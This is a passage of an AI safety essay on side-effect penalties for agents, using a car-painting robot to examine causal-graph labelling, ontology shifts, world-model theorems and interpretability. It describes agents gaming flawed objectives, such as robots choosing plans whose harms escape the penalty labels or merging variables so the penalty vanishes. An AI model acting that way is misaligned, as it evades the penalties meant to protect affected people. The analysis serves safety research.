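Choosing by hand which variables to merge is slow and error-prone in a large graph, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs* (Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues, 2026) automates the search by defining a type of coherent group called a conduit and giving an algorithm that finds every conduit in polynomial time. An earlier algorithm could take exponential time because it listed a narrower type of group, of which a graph can contain exponentially many.

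The algorithm builds a conduit from both ends. Applied to the robot's detailed graph, one such construction goes as follows:

1. Start with the colour. The action that causes it also causes the particles, so add the particles. These two variables and everything downstream of them are the colour, the particles and the surroundings.
2. Start with the colour again. The surroundings depend on it and also on the particles, so add the particles. These two variables and everything upstream of them are the action, the colour and the particles.
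3. Keep what the two lists share, which is the colour and the particles.

The group is coherent because a path runs from the action through the colour to the surroundings. It is therefore a conduit, and the algorithm would suggest to an engineer the merger that prevents the designer from penalising the particles separately. This merger is good by the algorithm's standards because it makes the graph smaller and creates no new causal connections.

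Tabell and colleagues let the user limit the search to certain variables, for example to keep a treatment and its outcome out of any merger. An engineer could use the same option to keep the particles out, but would have to know before simplifying the graph that the particles need a different label from the colour.

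## What happens when a learning agent changes its world model?

An engineer who merges or splits variables can recheck the labels afterwards, but a learning agent revises its variables as it learns, possibly without anyone noticing. The agent's world model is its internal model of how the world works, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. An ontology shift is a change in the basic variables or kinds of thing in this model. If the side-effect penalty relies on the agent's own causal graph, an ontology shift can change the penalty while the task and the world stay the same. The robot calculations below are again our own.

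### When every action affects everything

Arbital's article on low impact describes a penalty that counts the variables an action affects. During training, the agent has a small causal model in which most actions leave most of the world untouched, so the penalty favours plans that affect few variables. Later the agent learns more physics and models every action as slightly influencing every particle in that action's future. In this new model, all actions affect the same, maximum number of variables, so the penalty no longer influences which one the agent chooses. The article adds that this might happen only after the agent has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

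Suppose the car-painting robot is penalised β for each variable it changes. In a model with only the colour, the particles and the surroundings, ordinary paint changes two variables and particle paint changes three. In a model with a billion variables, either paint changes all of them. Standing still doesn't avoid the penalty, because even that decision switches transistors, which move electrons. Every option therefore has the same penalty, and the robot uses particle paint if it saves a little effort.

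Measuring the size of changes is an obvious improvement, which the robot's path-based penalty already makes. Arbital points out two difficulties. First, a penalty on the movement of atoms would drop to zero if the agent's new model contained only quarks. Second, small differences grow in a chaotic system such as the weather, so any paint job may eventually move the air about as much as any other.

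Labels have another problem at this level of detail. Pigment molecules and self-copying particles collide in wet paint, so a causal path can run from the sprayer to a particle, then to a pigment molecule, and then to the neighbour's fence. If the designer exempts every path that touches a pigment molecule, nearly all the damage is exempt. If the designer exempts only paths consisting entirely of pigment molecules, the robot is penalised for almost everything, including people seeing the colour. Neither rule recovers the original division into 1 exempt unit and 10 penalised ones.

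### Carrying a goal into a new model

Goals have the same difficulty as labels, and de Blanc (2011) proposed a method for addressing it in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal is no longer defined. An agent could avoid this by valuing only its own sensor readings, which don't depend on the model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings.

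His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In such a model, one table for each action gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table gives what the agent will observe in each state. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a table φ that translates each new state into old states, and a table ψ that translates each old state into new ones. Both can give probabilities instead of a single answer.
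2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the observations that the two models predict.
3. Adjust φ and ψ until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the utility of the old states that φ translates it into.

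If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new tables for an action, and A₀ and A₁ are the tables of observations, the quantity to minimise is

the sum over actions of [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D measures how badly the second table approximates the first. This follows the paper's prose. The formula printed there translates the observations as well as the states, and the tables' dimensions then don't match.

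De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at either end, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random tables, improved them step by step, and kept the best of ten runs:

| New place | Old place, according to φ | Utility |
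|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been the old third place, the new fourth place would have a utility of 1 and the middle about 0.5.

The translation is imperfect because a model with four places can't fully reproduce one with five. If the agent moves right from the middle, the new model predicts that it will reach place 4. Translating into the old model and back with de Blanc's tables gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50, although the agent can't get there in one move. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that large models would require too much computation.

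### From states to paths

De Blanc's method carries over a number attached to each state, but a task label is attached to a path, so the method alone is not enough. Suppose the robot's first model records only whether the car is painted, and the effects of painting are exempt from the penalty. The robot then learns to distinguish a pink car from a pink car covered in particles. The table φ translates both into "painted". This works for the goal, because the owner pays 5 for either car. But if we carry over the penalty in the same way, it is 0 for both, which exempts the particles only because the old model did not represent them.

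To carry over labels, we need to translate variables as well as states, so that we know which new variable has replaced the colour. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study when this is possible for learned models in which each concept corresponds to its own block of variables. Re-expressing the variables inside a block preserves every such arrangement, and so does moving variables to new positions while keeping track of which block they belong to. They prove that any other one-to-one change of representation breaks at least one arrangement, although a particular arrangement may survive.

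Their counterexample has two yes-or-no variables, and the new representation replaces one of them with a variable that records whether the two differ. In the robot's case, the new model keeps the colour C but replaces the particles R with E, which is 1 if exactly one of C and R is 1.

| Action | C | R | E | Change in surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
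| Particle paint | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

Suppose the path through C keeps its label. To find the unlabelled effect, we leave C at 0 and give E the value that the action produces. For ordinary paint, which is safe, this gives C = 0 and E = 1. These values describe particles on an unpainted car, so the penalty is 10. For particle paint, C and E are both 0, which describes an untouched car, so the penalty is 0 even though this paint is dangerous.

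Every combination of C and E is a possible state of the world, so we can't dismiss this result as we could a half-pink car. De Blanc's method would find a perfect translation here, because each new state matches exactly one old state. The error appears only when we treat C and E as variables that can change separately. Changing the colour while leaving the particles alone means changing both C and E. Zaghw and colleagues' counterexample is theoretical, and a learned model might never contain such an awkward variable.

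### Three rules for new paths

Even when the variables translate well, the designer needs a rule for labelling paths that the old model didn't have. The designer could give a new path the label of the path it replaces, start it without a label, or have a person decide whenever the translation is ambiguous.

Suppose the robot again starts with one variable for "painted", with its path exempt. It then learns that particle paint does 10 units of damage and that a pink car draws visitors to the street, a change of 3 units that the owner accepts. The original unit of change from the colour keeps its label. The last column assumes a penalty weight of 2 and a reward of 5 for the job.

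| Rule | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paths inherit the label | 0 | 0 | uses either paint |
| New paths have no label | 3 | 13 | leaves the car alone |
| A person judges each path correctly | 0 | 10 | uses ordinary paint |

Inheritance exempts harm that nobody knew about when they chose the label, as it did with the paint fumes. It also requires an old path to copy the label from, and there may be none if the robot discovers that its charger is heating the garage.

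Starting without a label is safer at first, but the more the robot learns about what follows from a pink car, the lower it scores for the same work. It also gains an incentive to keep visitors away. As with repeated splitting, enough learning brings back the penalty on total change.

Asking a person gives the right answer in the table because there are only two questions. A model with six layers of ten variables, where each variable influences every variable in the next layer, has a million paths from the first layer to the last. Checking them all at 440 a day, the rate in Yudkowsky's example, would take more than six years. De Blanc also notes that programmers may not understand a model that an agent has learned from experience, so they may not know what they are being asked.

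The agent could ask only about ambiguous paths, but it would have to recognise them. It could use De Blanc's φ to identify the middle of the corridor, which φ divides between two old places. φ wouldn't help it identify the particles, because φ translates both painted cars into "painted" with certainty. The reverse table ψ would help, because it has to divide "painted" between two new states. But almost any increase in detail divides old states, so an agent that asked about every division would soon face the million questions again.

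### Do capable agents have a causal model?

These rules assume that the agent has a causal model with variables we can label, but many agents are trained without being required to learn one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that some agents must have learned one anyway. Their result applies to an agent that still makes the best decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment, provided it is told what has changed. For almost all such tasks, we can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities by observing how the agent's decisions shift. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested this on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, measuring how errors in the reconstructed graph depended on the quality of the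 agent's decisions.

Two of the theorem's conditions limit its use for side effects. The theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. If the robot's owner pays for the colour alone, the particles don't influence the robot's utility, so the theorem doesn't imply that the robot has a model of them. Adding a penalty for the damage helps only if someone measures the damage independently, because a penalty that the robot calculates from its own graph omits any damage missing from that graph. The theorem also excludes tasks in which the decision affects utility by changing the environment, as painting a car does. Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the proof to such tasks.

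Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first move reveals which goal is more achievable, and enough of these choices reveal how likely each action is to lead to each state. For a transition with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

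√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 1%, it is about 0.02, which is twice the probability. The agent could therefore meet the standard with a model in which the event never happens. For example, if particles escape from one paint job in a hundred, a robot could count as competent without having learned that particles can escape.

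Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The result doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, because their choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows, in a narrower theorem for more specialised agents, that competence over a fixed distribution of tasks implies a partial world model. Another follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the main result to agents that can't see the whole environment.

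None of this gives the designer a graph to label. Richens and colleagues' method requires the experimenter to already have a list of states. It also doesn't determine causal direction between variables that change in the same step. For example, a robot could plan well without its choices revealing whether the coating of particles makes the car pink or the pink coat carries the particles.

### Looking for a variable inside a network

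A designer with access to the agent's neural network could look for the variables directly. In the usual test, researchers propose a simple algorithm that the network might be using and choose one of the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. The network adds 47 and 35, which needs a carry, and then 21 and 14, which doesn't. The researchers take the part of its internal state that supposedly holds the carry and copy its value from the second sum into the first. If they have found the right part, the first answer should change from 82 to 72.

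The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the network's internal state to put the variable in one place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map is unrestricted, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm. The main conditions are that the network solves the task, that its layers keep different inputs distinct, that every layer can still produce every answer, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers.

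In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The proposed algorithm used a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible map between the algorithm and the model, the test gave a perfect score on untrained models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which couldn't do the task. A designer who looked for "colour" and "particles" this way might therefore find them in a network that doesn't represent them.

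One possible safeguard is to test the map on new material, and in this experiment the map failed on names it hadn't seen in training. Another is to allow only simple, linear maps, whose scores followed the model's real ability more closely.

But linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map on a competent language model to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The map succeeded by joining two unrelated directions in the network's internal state, one that separates men from women and one that pushes the verb towards the plural. Changing the first through the map then changed the second.

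They found the same pattern with the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the variable had seemed plausible. Their map could control the carry, but deleting the two directions it used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model normally adds without those two directions, though it isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. A designer who put a task label on such a variable would be labeling a path that the agent's own calculations don't follow.

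### Several explanations for one network

The test can also have too many correct answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR alone. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found that both fitted, with 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

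The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control it. But a label on a causal path may make sense under only one of them. For example, we can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and a label on the path through "both" makes sense only under the first. If the two explanations fit equally well, the designer's choice between them decides which paths are exempt.

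Yavuz (2026) later looked for the same problem in language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* He used two-step riddles, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a question about the first step. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the intermediate one. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the riddles where replacing all 12 changed the answer, he found two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were less common when the model was confident.

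If a designer labels or cuts the path through one such group, the same influence may travel through the other. This would be easier to handle if the alternative groups always did the same thing, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable.

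### Accident and selection

A side effect can end up on a labelled path because the agent learned a coarse model. If every tin of pink paint in its training contained particles, the robot has no reason to represent the paint and the particles separately. If the damage is rare, the robot may not represent it at all. The error bound of Richens and colleagues allows such omissions and mergers, as does Richens and Everitt's result about weak causal links, but neither paper tested labels. The evidence therefore shows that capable agents could merge variables by accident, but it doesn't include an observed case of this moving a harm onto an exempt path.

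Optimisation can have the same result even when the graph is fixed. Suppose the robot has 1,000 plans for painting the car, and the labels miss the harm in only 10 of them. A robot that chose at random would pick one of these 1% of the time. If the 10 plans also save a little effort, a robot that picks the highest-scoring plan will always choose one of them. As in Yudkowsky's objection to learned predictors, the problem gets worse as a smarter agent searches more plans. Experiments provide good evidence that agents exploit flawed objectives. Examples include the agent that put the vase back on the conveyor belt and the one that blocked the camera to score twice. Those experiments didn't use path labels, but their agents searched for high-scoring behaviour in the same way.

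Training could also change the world model. Suppose the owner again pays 2 extra for gloss. With separate variables for colour and particles, a cautious robot uses ordinary paint and scores 5. If it merges them into one labelled variable, the penalty disappears and it can score 7 with particle paint. Rewarding accurate prediction too would not prevent the merger, because the merged variable still predicts the damage. Training can cause this merger only if the designer lets the penalised score influence how the world model learns.

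The evidence for this last route is an analogy. In both studies, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to score well on a test of causal structure, and the training produced maps that scored well without describing how the network works. A world model trained to get a low penalty would be under similar pressure, but they were training a tool for analysing a network, not an agent with something to gain.

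Accident and selection can also combine, since an agent may merge two variables by accident and then find plans that benefit from the merger. An experimenter could tell the two apart by training two world models on the same experience, with only one receiving feedback from the penalty. If both models merge the colour with the particles, the cause is probably the data. If only the penalised model does, the cause is probably the penalty. The direction of the errors is another clue, because accidental mergers should sometimes raise the penalty and sometimes lower it, whereas selection should mostly produce mergers that lower it.

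## How can the labels be made less dependent on the chosen graph?

If every task had one right set of variables, a designer could attach the labels to those variables and translate any other graph into them. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for such variables, mostly for other purposes. Other proposals allow for the possibility that several graphs describe the same task, and are meant to limit the harm a bad graph can do. The calculations about the robot and the conclusions about labels are again our own.

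### Criteria for choosing variables

In 2016, the philosopher James Woodward, who defines causes by what interventions on them would change, set out criteria for choosing causal variables. McDonald explains in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that some of these criteria apply to a variable by itself, such as the requirement that its values exclude one another. McDonald adds that the values should cover every possibility that matters. Other criteria apply to a variable's relations with the rest of the model. One of these is stability, which means that a cause keeps its effect when background conditions change.

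These criteria can rule out some dangerous graphs. Suppose the robot's designer labels the path through the colour C (1 if the car is pink) and needs a second variable to complete the description. The obvious choice is R (1 if the robot has released particles), so that the change in the surroundings is Y = C + 10R. The earlier alternatives E (1 if exactly one of C and R is 1) and V = C − R also lose no information.

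| Second variable | Equation for Y | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | C + 10R | 0 | 10 |
| E | 11C + 10E − 20CE | 10 | 0 |
| V | 11C − 10V | 10 | 0 |

The stability test counts against E, because raising E from 0 to 1 adds 10 units of change if the car is white and removes 10 if it is pink. But V passes, since raising it by 1 always lowers Y by 10. The rule against logically related variables excludes V in the original problem but not, as we saw, if the robot can also vacuum up existing particles.

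Halpern and Hitchcock expect this kind of result. They write that such considerations usually don't single out one choice of variables, but do help people defend or criticise a model. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result about equivalent descriptions to linear structural equation models in general, and asked whether a preference for simpler systems could help to choose between equivalent descriptions. Preferring simplicity can lead to the wrong labels, as with the weak batch of particles described earlier, where the simplest graph that predicts Y would merge the colour with the particles.

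The criteria are also harder to apply to social concepts than to physical ones. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that Woodward's recommendations are difficult to apply to the concepts social scientists use. Many side effects involve concepts of this kind, such as a neighbour's annoyance or a town's trust in robots.

### As specific as the effect requires

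Under Woodward's criterion of proportionality, a cause should be described in enough detail to show when the effect would have been different, and no more. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon named Sophie pecks only at red things, and she pecks at a scarlet paint chip. The variable "red or not red" is proportional to her pecking, while a variable that lists every shade is too detailed, because changing taupe to cyan doesn't affect whether she pecks. In a similar example from *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a 32-pound picture falls off a wall, and the proportional cause is that it weighed more than 20 pounds.

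The right level therefore depends on the effect. The robot earns 5 for a pink car, whichever paint it uses, so the colour is proportional to the reward. But the colour is too coarse to explain the change in the surroundings, which also depends on the particles. This suggests the rule that a labelled variable should be proportional to the task's success. A merged variable with the values "untouched", "pink" and "pink with particles" breaks this rule, because the last two values earn the same reward. The designer should therefore label C, but all three graphs in the table above already do that.

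Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that proportionality can't do even the job it was designed for. A variable with only the values "cyan" and "scarlet" also corresponds exactly to whether Sophie pecks, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer "red or not red". McDonald replies that the two-colour variable leaves out possibilities, since a paint chip could be beige. The variable would be acceptable near a factory that made chips only in cyan and scarlet.

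McDonald's reply saves the criterion by making it depend on the available alternatives, which for the robot are the paints the shop sells. If the shop sells only particle paint, "painted or not" covers every possibility and is proportional to both the reward and the damage. The designer would then have no reason to separate colour from particles until the shop also sold ordinary paint.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, revised the definition of proportionality in response to critics and added the idea of conditional irrelevance. Extra detail is conditionally irrelevant if it makes no further difference to the effect once the coarser variable has its value. By this test, a designer could leave out the brand of the robot's brush if it changes nothing once the colour and the particles are fixed. But *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* asks whether Woodward's theory ever recommends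 discarding a detail that does make a small difference, as people routinely do. If it doesn't, the test would almost never let a designer stop adding variables to the graph of a real garage.

### What the agent can do

Dominik Janzing and Sergio Hernan Garrido Mejia argue in *Phenomenological Causality* that for some variables, causal relations depend on which actions are available. Their simplest example has two pairs of variables. X₁ determines Y₁, and Y₂ determines X₂:

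Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂

The system can also be described using only the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that X̄ causes Ȳ, because raising X₁ by 2 raises both averages by 1, while raising Y₁ by 2 raises only Ȳ. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude that Ȳ causes X̄, because raising Y₂ moves both averages, while raising X₂ moves only X̄. Each conclusion is correct for the actions that person can take.

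Janzing and Garrido Mejia therefore propose to start from a set of elementary actions. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes the relation. In their example, a player has an urn of red and blue balls and can swap a ball for one of the other color, or add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but preserves the total, and so preserves the relation between the two numbers. Adding or removing a red ball changes the total but leaves the number of blue balls alone. By this definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones.

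The definition has the odd consequence that the same action can be exempt or penalized depending on which other elementary action is possible. Suppose a robot has to increase the number of blue balls and does so by swapping a red ball for a blue one. If the designer exempts everything downstream of the goal, the loss of the red ball is exempt. But if the other elementary action were to add or remove a blue ball, the causal direction would be reversed, so the loss would no longer be downstream of the goal and the penalty would apply.

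This isn't completely arbitrary. The second robot could have added a blue ball without touching the red ones, so it makes sense to penalise the swap. But the first robot could have made up for its swap by adding a red ball, and the exemption gives it no reason to. A graph built from the agent's actions is useful because it leaves out distinctions that the agent can't act on, but any new tool can change the graph, and somebody still has to decide which actions count as elementary.

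### Variables that different learners share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one learner's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They study latent variables, which a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

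Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is an approximate example. We can determine it from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once we know it, the detailed motion in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

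Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, Alice can be certain that it determines hers exactly when hers is natural. Mediation means that everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variable. That includes Alice's variable if it is natural, because it can then be read from either X₁ or X₂. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice can be certain only if hers can be read from each.

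This result matters for agents that change their world model. If two photographs of the car show its colour but not its particles, and have nothing else in common, the colour is a natural latent. Any later model that predicts the photographs equally well, and explains what they share, must contain enough information to recover the colour, so the designer could find the labelled variable again.

However, the natural latent depends heavily on the choice of observables. Suppose we use two close-up patches of paintwork, each showing both colour and particles. Colour alone no longer satisfies mediation, because if one patch of a pink car has particles, so does the other. The natural latent is now the pair of colour and particles, which is the merged variable that caused the earlier problem. Natural latents are also unique only up to re-expression, so the pair C and R is no more natural than the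 pair U = C + R and V = C − R.

A designer could get around this by defining the colour through the photographs and the particles through two samples of air. If each definition gives a natural latent, the designer can recover both variables in any suitable new model and compute the penalty in the original terms. But somebody would have to think of sampling the air before the robot releases anything. And Wentworth and Lorell note that some pairs of observables have no natural latent.

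Approximation can also miss rare harms. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in each batch. The batches nearly always agree. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her first result, where a single fair coin flip has 1 bit. That is close enough for most purposes. But if particles escape from one paint job in a hundred, a variable that records whether they escaped has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty in total, so a translation could meet the same bound and lose the variable completely.

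### Splitting labelled variables

None of these approaches picks out one level of detail for every task, but each task limits how coarse or fine the graph can be. The variables must be fine enough that effects which should be labelled differently follow different paths. They must also be coarse enough for someone to recognise the task in them, so a graph of individual molecules would be too detailed. Within these limits, a designer can start with a coarse graph and split a labelled variable whenever its parts should have different labels.

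Halpern and Hitchcock make this precise by defining a new variable as a refinement of an old one if each old value corresponds to a set of new values. For example, "painted" corresponds to "painted with particles" and "painted without particles". The designer can then find values that may need splitting with a simple search for two ways of completing the task that change the surroundings by different amounts. Both paints give the value "painted", but one changes the surroundings by 1 unit and the other by 11, so the designer should ask what accounts for the other 10.

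The designer can stop when no remaining split could change what the robot does. Suppose the robot's best plan beats the next one by a score of g, and the penalty weight is β. A hidden effect of size e adds at most βe to the penalty on the best plan, so it matters only if

e > g/β

In the paint fumes example, ordinary paint scored 5 and water-based paint 4.9, so g is 0.1. With β = 2, any hidden effect above 0.05 units could change the choice. The fumes had an effect of 0.6 units, so that split was worth making. A designer who raises β out of caution has to split further, because smaller effects then matter.

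This stopping rule needs a limit on the total of the effects still hidden, since ten effects of 0.01 units would together exceed 0.05. The search also finds only harms the model already predicts. If the robot's model doesn't include the damage from the particles, both paints appear to change the surroundings by the same amount, and the search gives the designer no reason to split.

### The worst penalty over several graphs

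A designer who can't decide between graphs could compute the penalty in each and use the highest. Earlier calculations give these penalties for the robot's detailed graph, the merged graph and the graph with U and V:

| Graph and labelled path | Penalty, ordinary paint | Penalty, particle paint |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, path through the colour | 0 | 10 |
| Merged, path through the paint job | 0 | 0 |
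| U and V, path through U | 4.5 | 0 |
| Highest of the three | 4.5 | 10 |
| Average of the three | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The highest penalties put the paints back in the right order. They also guarantee that the penalty on a harmful action is never lower than it should be, as long as a correct graph is in the set. Averaging gives the right order here too, but unlike the maximum, an average can change when a graph is duplicated. With three more copies of the U and V graph, the averages become 3 for ordinary paint and 1.7 for particle paint, so somebody could reverse the order by submitting the same bad graph several times.

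The drawback is that harmless paint now incurs a penalty of 4.5. The robot scores 5 − 4.5β for doing its job properly, so it will leave the car alone once β exceeds about 1.1. Under a plain penalty on total change, it would keep working until β reached 5, because ordinary paint changes the surroundings by only 1 unit. The designer could cap the penalty at the total change, which would give penalties of 1 and 10, but the robot could then avoid the penalty by offsetting its own effects.

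Admitting more graphs makes the problem worse, because the maximum can rise but never fall. For example, replacing U with C − 0.9R and keeping V changes the equation to Y = 110U − 109V. This equation predicts everything correctly, but the penalty on ordinary paint is now 109. If any re-expression is allowed, the penalty can grow without limit.

Somebody therefore has to decide which graphs to admit. Excluding logically related variables would remove the U and V graph from the robot's original problem and leave penalties of 0 and 10, which are correct. If the robot chose the graphs, it would gain by admitting only the merged one, and so would a manufacturer that wanted its robots to look productive. The owner of the fence next door has the opposite interest and could gain by submitting graphs like the last one. Both sides could propose graphs and a neutral party could reject the unreasonable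 ones, much as in a court case. The neutral party would need a reason for each rejection, and the criteria for choosing variables provide only some of those reasons.

### Listing the effects of success

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the proposal about the robot that builds a house, has suggested a two-part check. First, the agent lists the effects that come with achieving the goal, and a scoring rule judges whether they are acceptable. For an agent that has to make money, the list might include a product being sold and other people having less money. The second part checks that the listed effects account for everything else the plan changes, by comparing the plan's consequences with what would have followed if only the listed effects had occurred.

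The first entry on the robot's list is that the car is pink. Setting the colour by intervention changes the surroundings by 1 unit. Ordinary paint also changes them by 1 unit, so the list explains the whole change, but particle paint leaves 10 units unexplained. The robot must either drop the plan or add the particles to the list, and someone will then have to judge them.

The second part alone doesn't remove the dependence on the graph:

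| Listed effect of particle paint | Change explained | Change unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The car is pink | 1 | 10 |
| The paint job is "pink with particles" | 11 | 0 |
| U is 2 | 11 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the plan passes the second part, so only the first can stop it. A person who reads "pink with particles" will probably object, but nobody would know whether to object to "U is 2", so the list helps only if the agent can translate it into terms people understand. Taylor concedes that the proposal moves most of the problem into this translation. She thinks the problem belongs there, because a method for mapping an agent's concepts onto human ones would have many other uses.

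The scoring rule is another difficulty. Another researcher replied that people want an AI to make money by inventing and selling gadgets, but not by running a Ponzi scheme or selling gadgets that catch fire. Telling these apart seemed to require a complete account of human values. Taylor answered that the rule could be conservative and reject plans whose range of outcomes looks dangerous, without ranking all the acceptable ones. This is plausible for bank robbery, but it might also reject most ordinary business. Taylor also saw a problem with effects on people. Someone will see the robot building a house, and it isn't clear how to list that effect without a model of what people notice and think.

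### What most ways of doing the task would cause

Arbital suggests exempting whatever follows from most ways of doing the task. This requires a list of plans that achieve the goal and a prediction of what each would cause, but it doesn't require dividing effects by path. Re-expressing the colour and the particles as U and V therefore doesn't change the result.

The level of detail still matters, though, because it affects how the plans are counted. In the earlier example of the shop with ten brands, the designer could merge the nine brands of particle paint into one plan. Only half of the plans would then release particles, so the release would no longer be an effect of most plans. Weighting each plan by how likely a careful painter would be to choose it might give a better answer, but that answer would then depend on the weights, as it depended on the labels before.

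Arbital's nuclear plant objection shows why typical behaviour is a poor target even when everyone agrees on the weights. Suppose most ways of shutting down a plant release 2 units of radioactivity and a slower way releases none. If the designer exempts the typical effect from the penalty, the agent has no reason to choose the slower way. If the penalty instead measures distance from the typical result, the agent is penalised for releasing nothing.

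The designer could exempt only the smallest change that any way of doing the task would cause. This fixes the nuclear example and gives the robot's two paints the right penalties, 0 and 10, without a separate variable for the particles. But it brings back the faults of judging effects by necessity. The robot would gain by hiding the car under a sheet, and if the shop had only particle paint left, all the damage would be exempt.

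### Measuring lost options instead

The most radical repair is to give up on paths and penalise an agent for changing what it could do later. Alex Turner, who had proposed whitelisting as TurnTrout, helped develop one such method, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define its reward for taking action a in state s as

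R(s, a) − λ × average over auxiliary goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

R is the task reward, λ is the penalty weight, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i after the action. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to do what people really want.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals: an intact fence tomorrow (worth 10) and a white car tomorrow (worth 1). Either paint lowers the value of the car goal to 0.8, because the robot would first have to repaint the car. Particle paint also lowers the value of the fence goal to 0, because the fence will be gone. The average change is 0.1 for ordinary paint and 5.1 for particle paint. These figures are the same whether the model uses C and R or U and V, because they depend on which states the robot can reach, not on how the model describes them.

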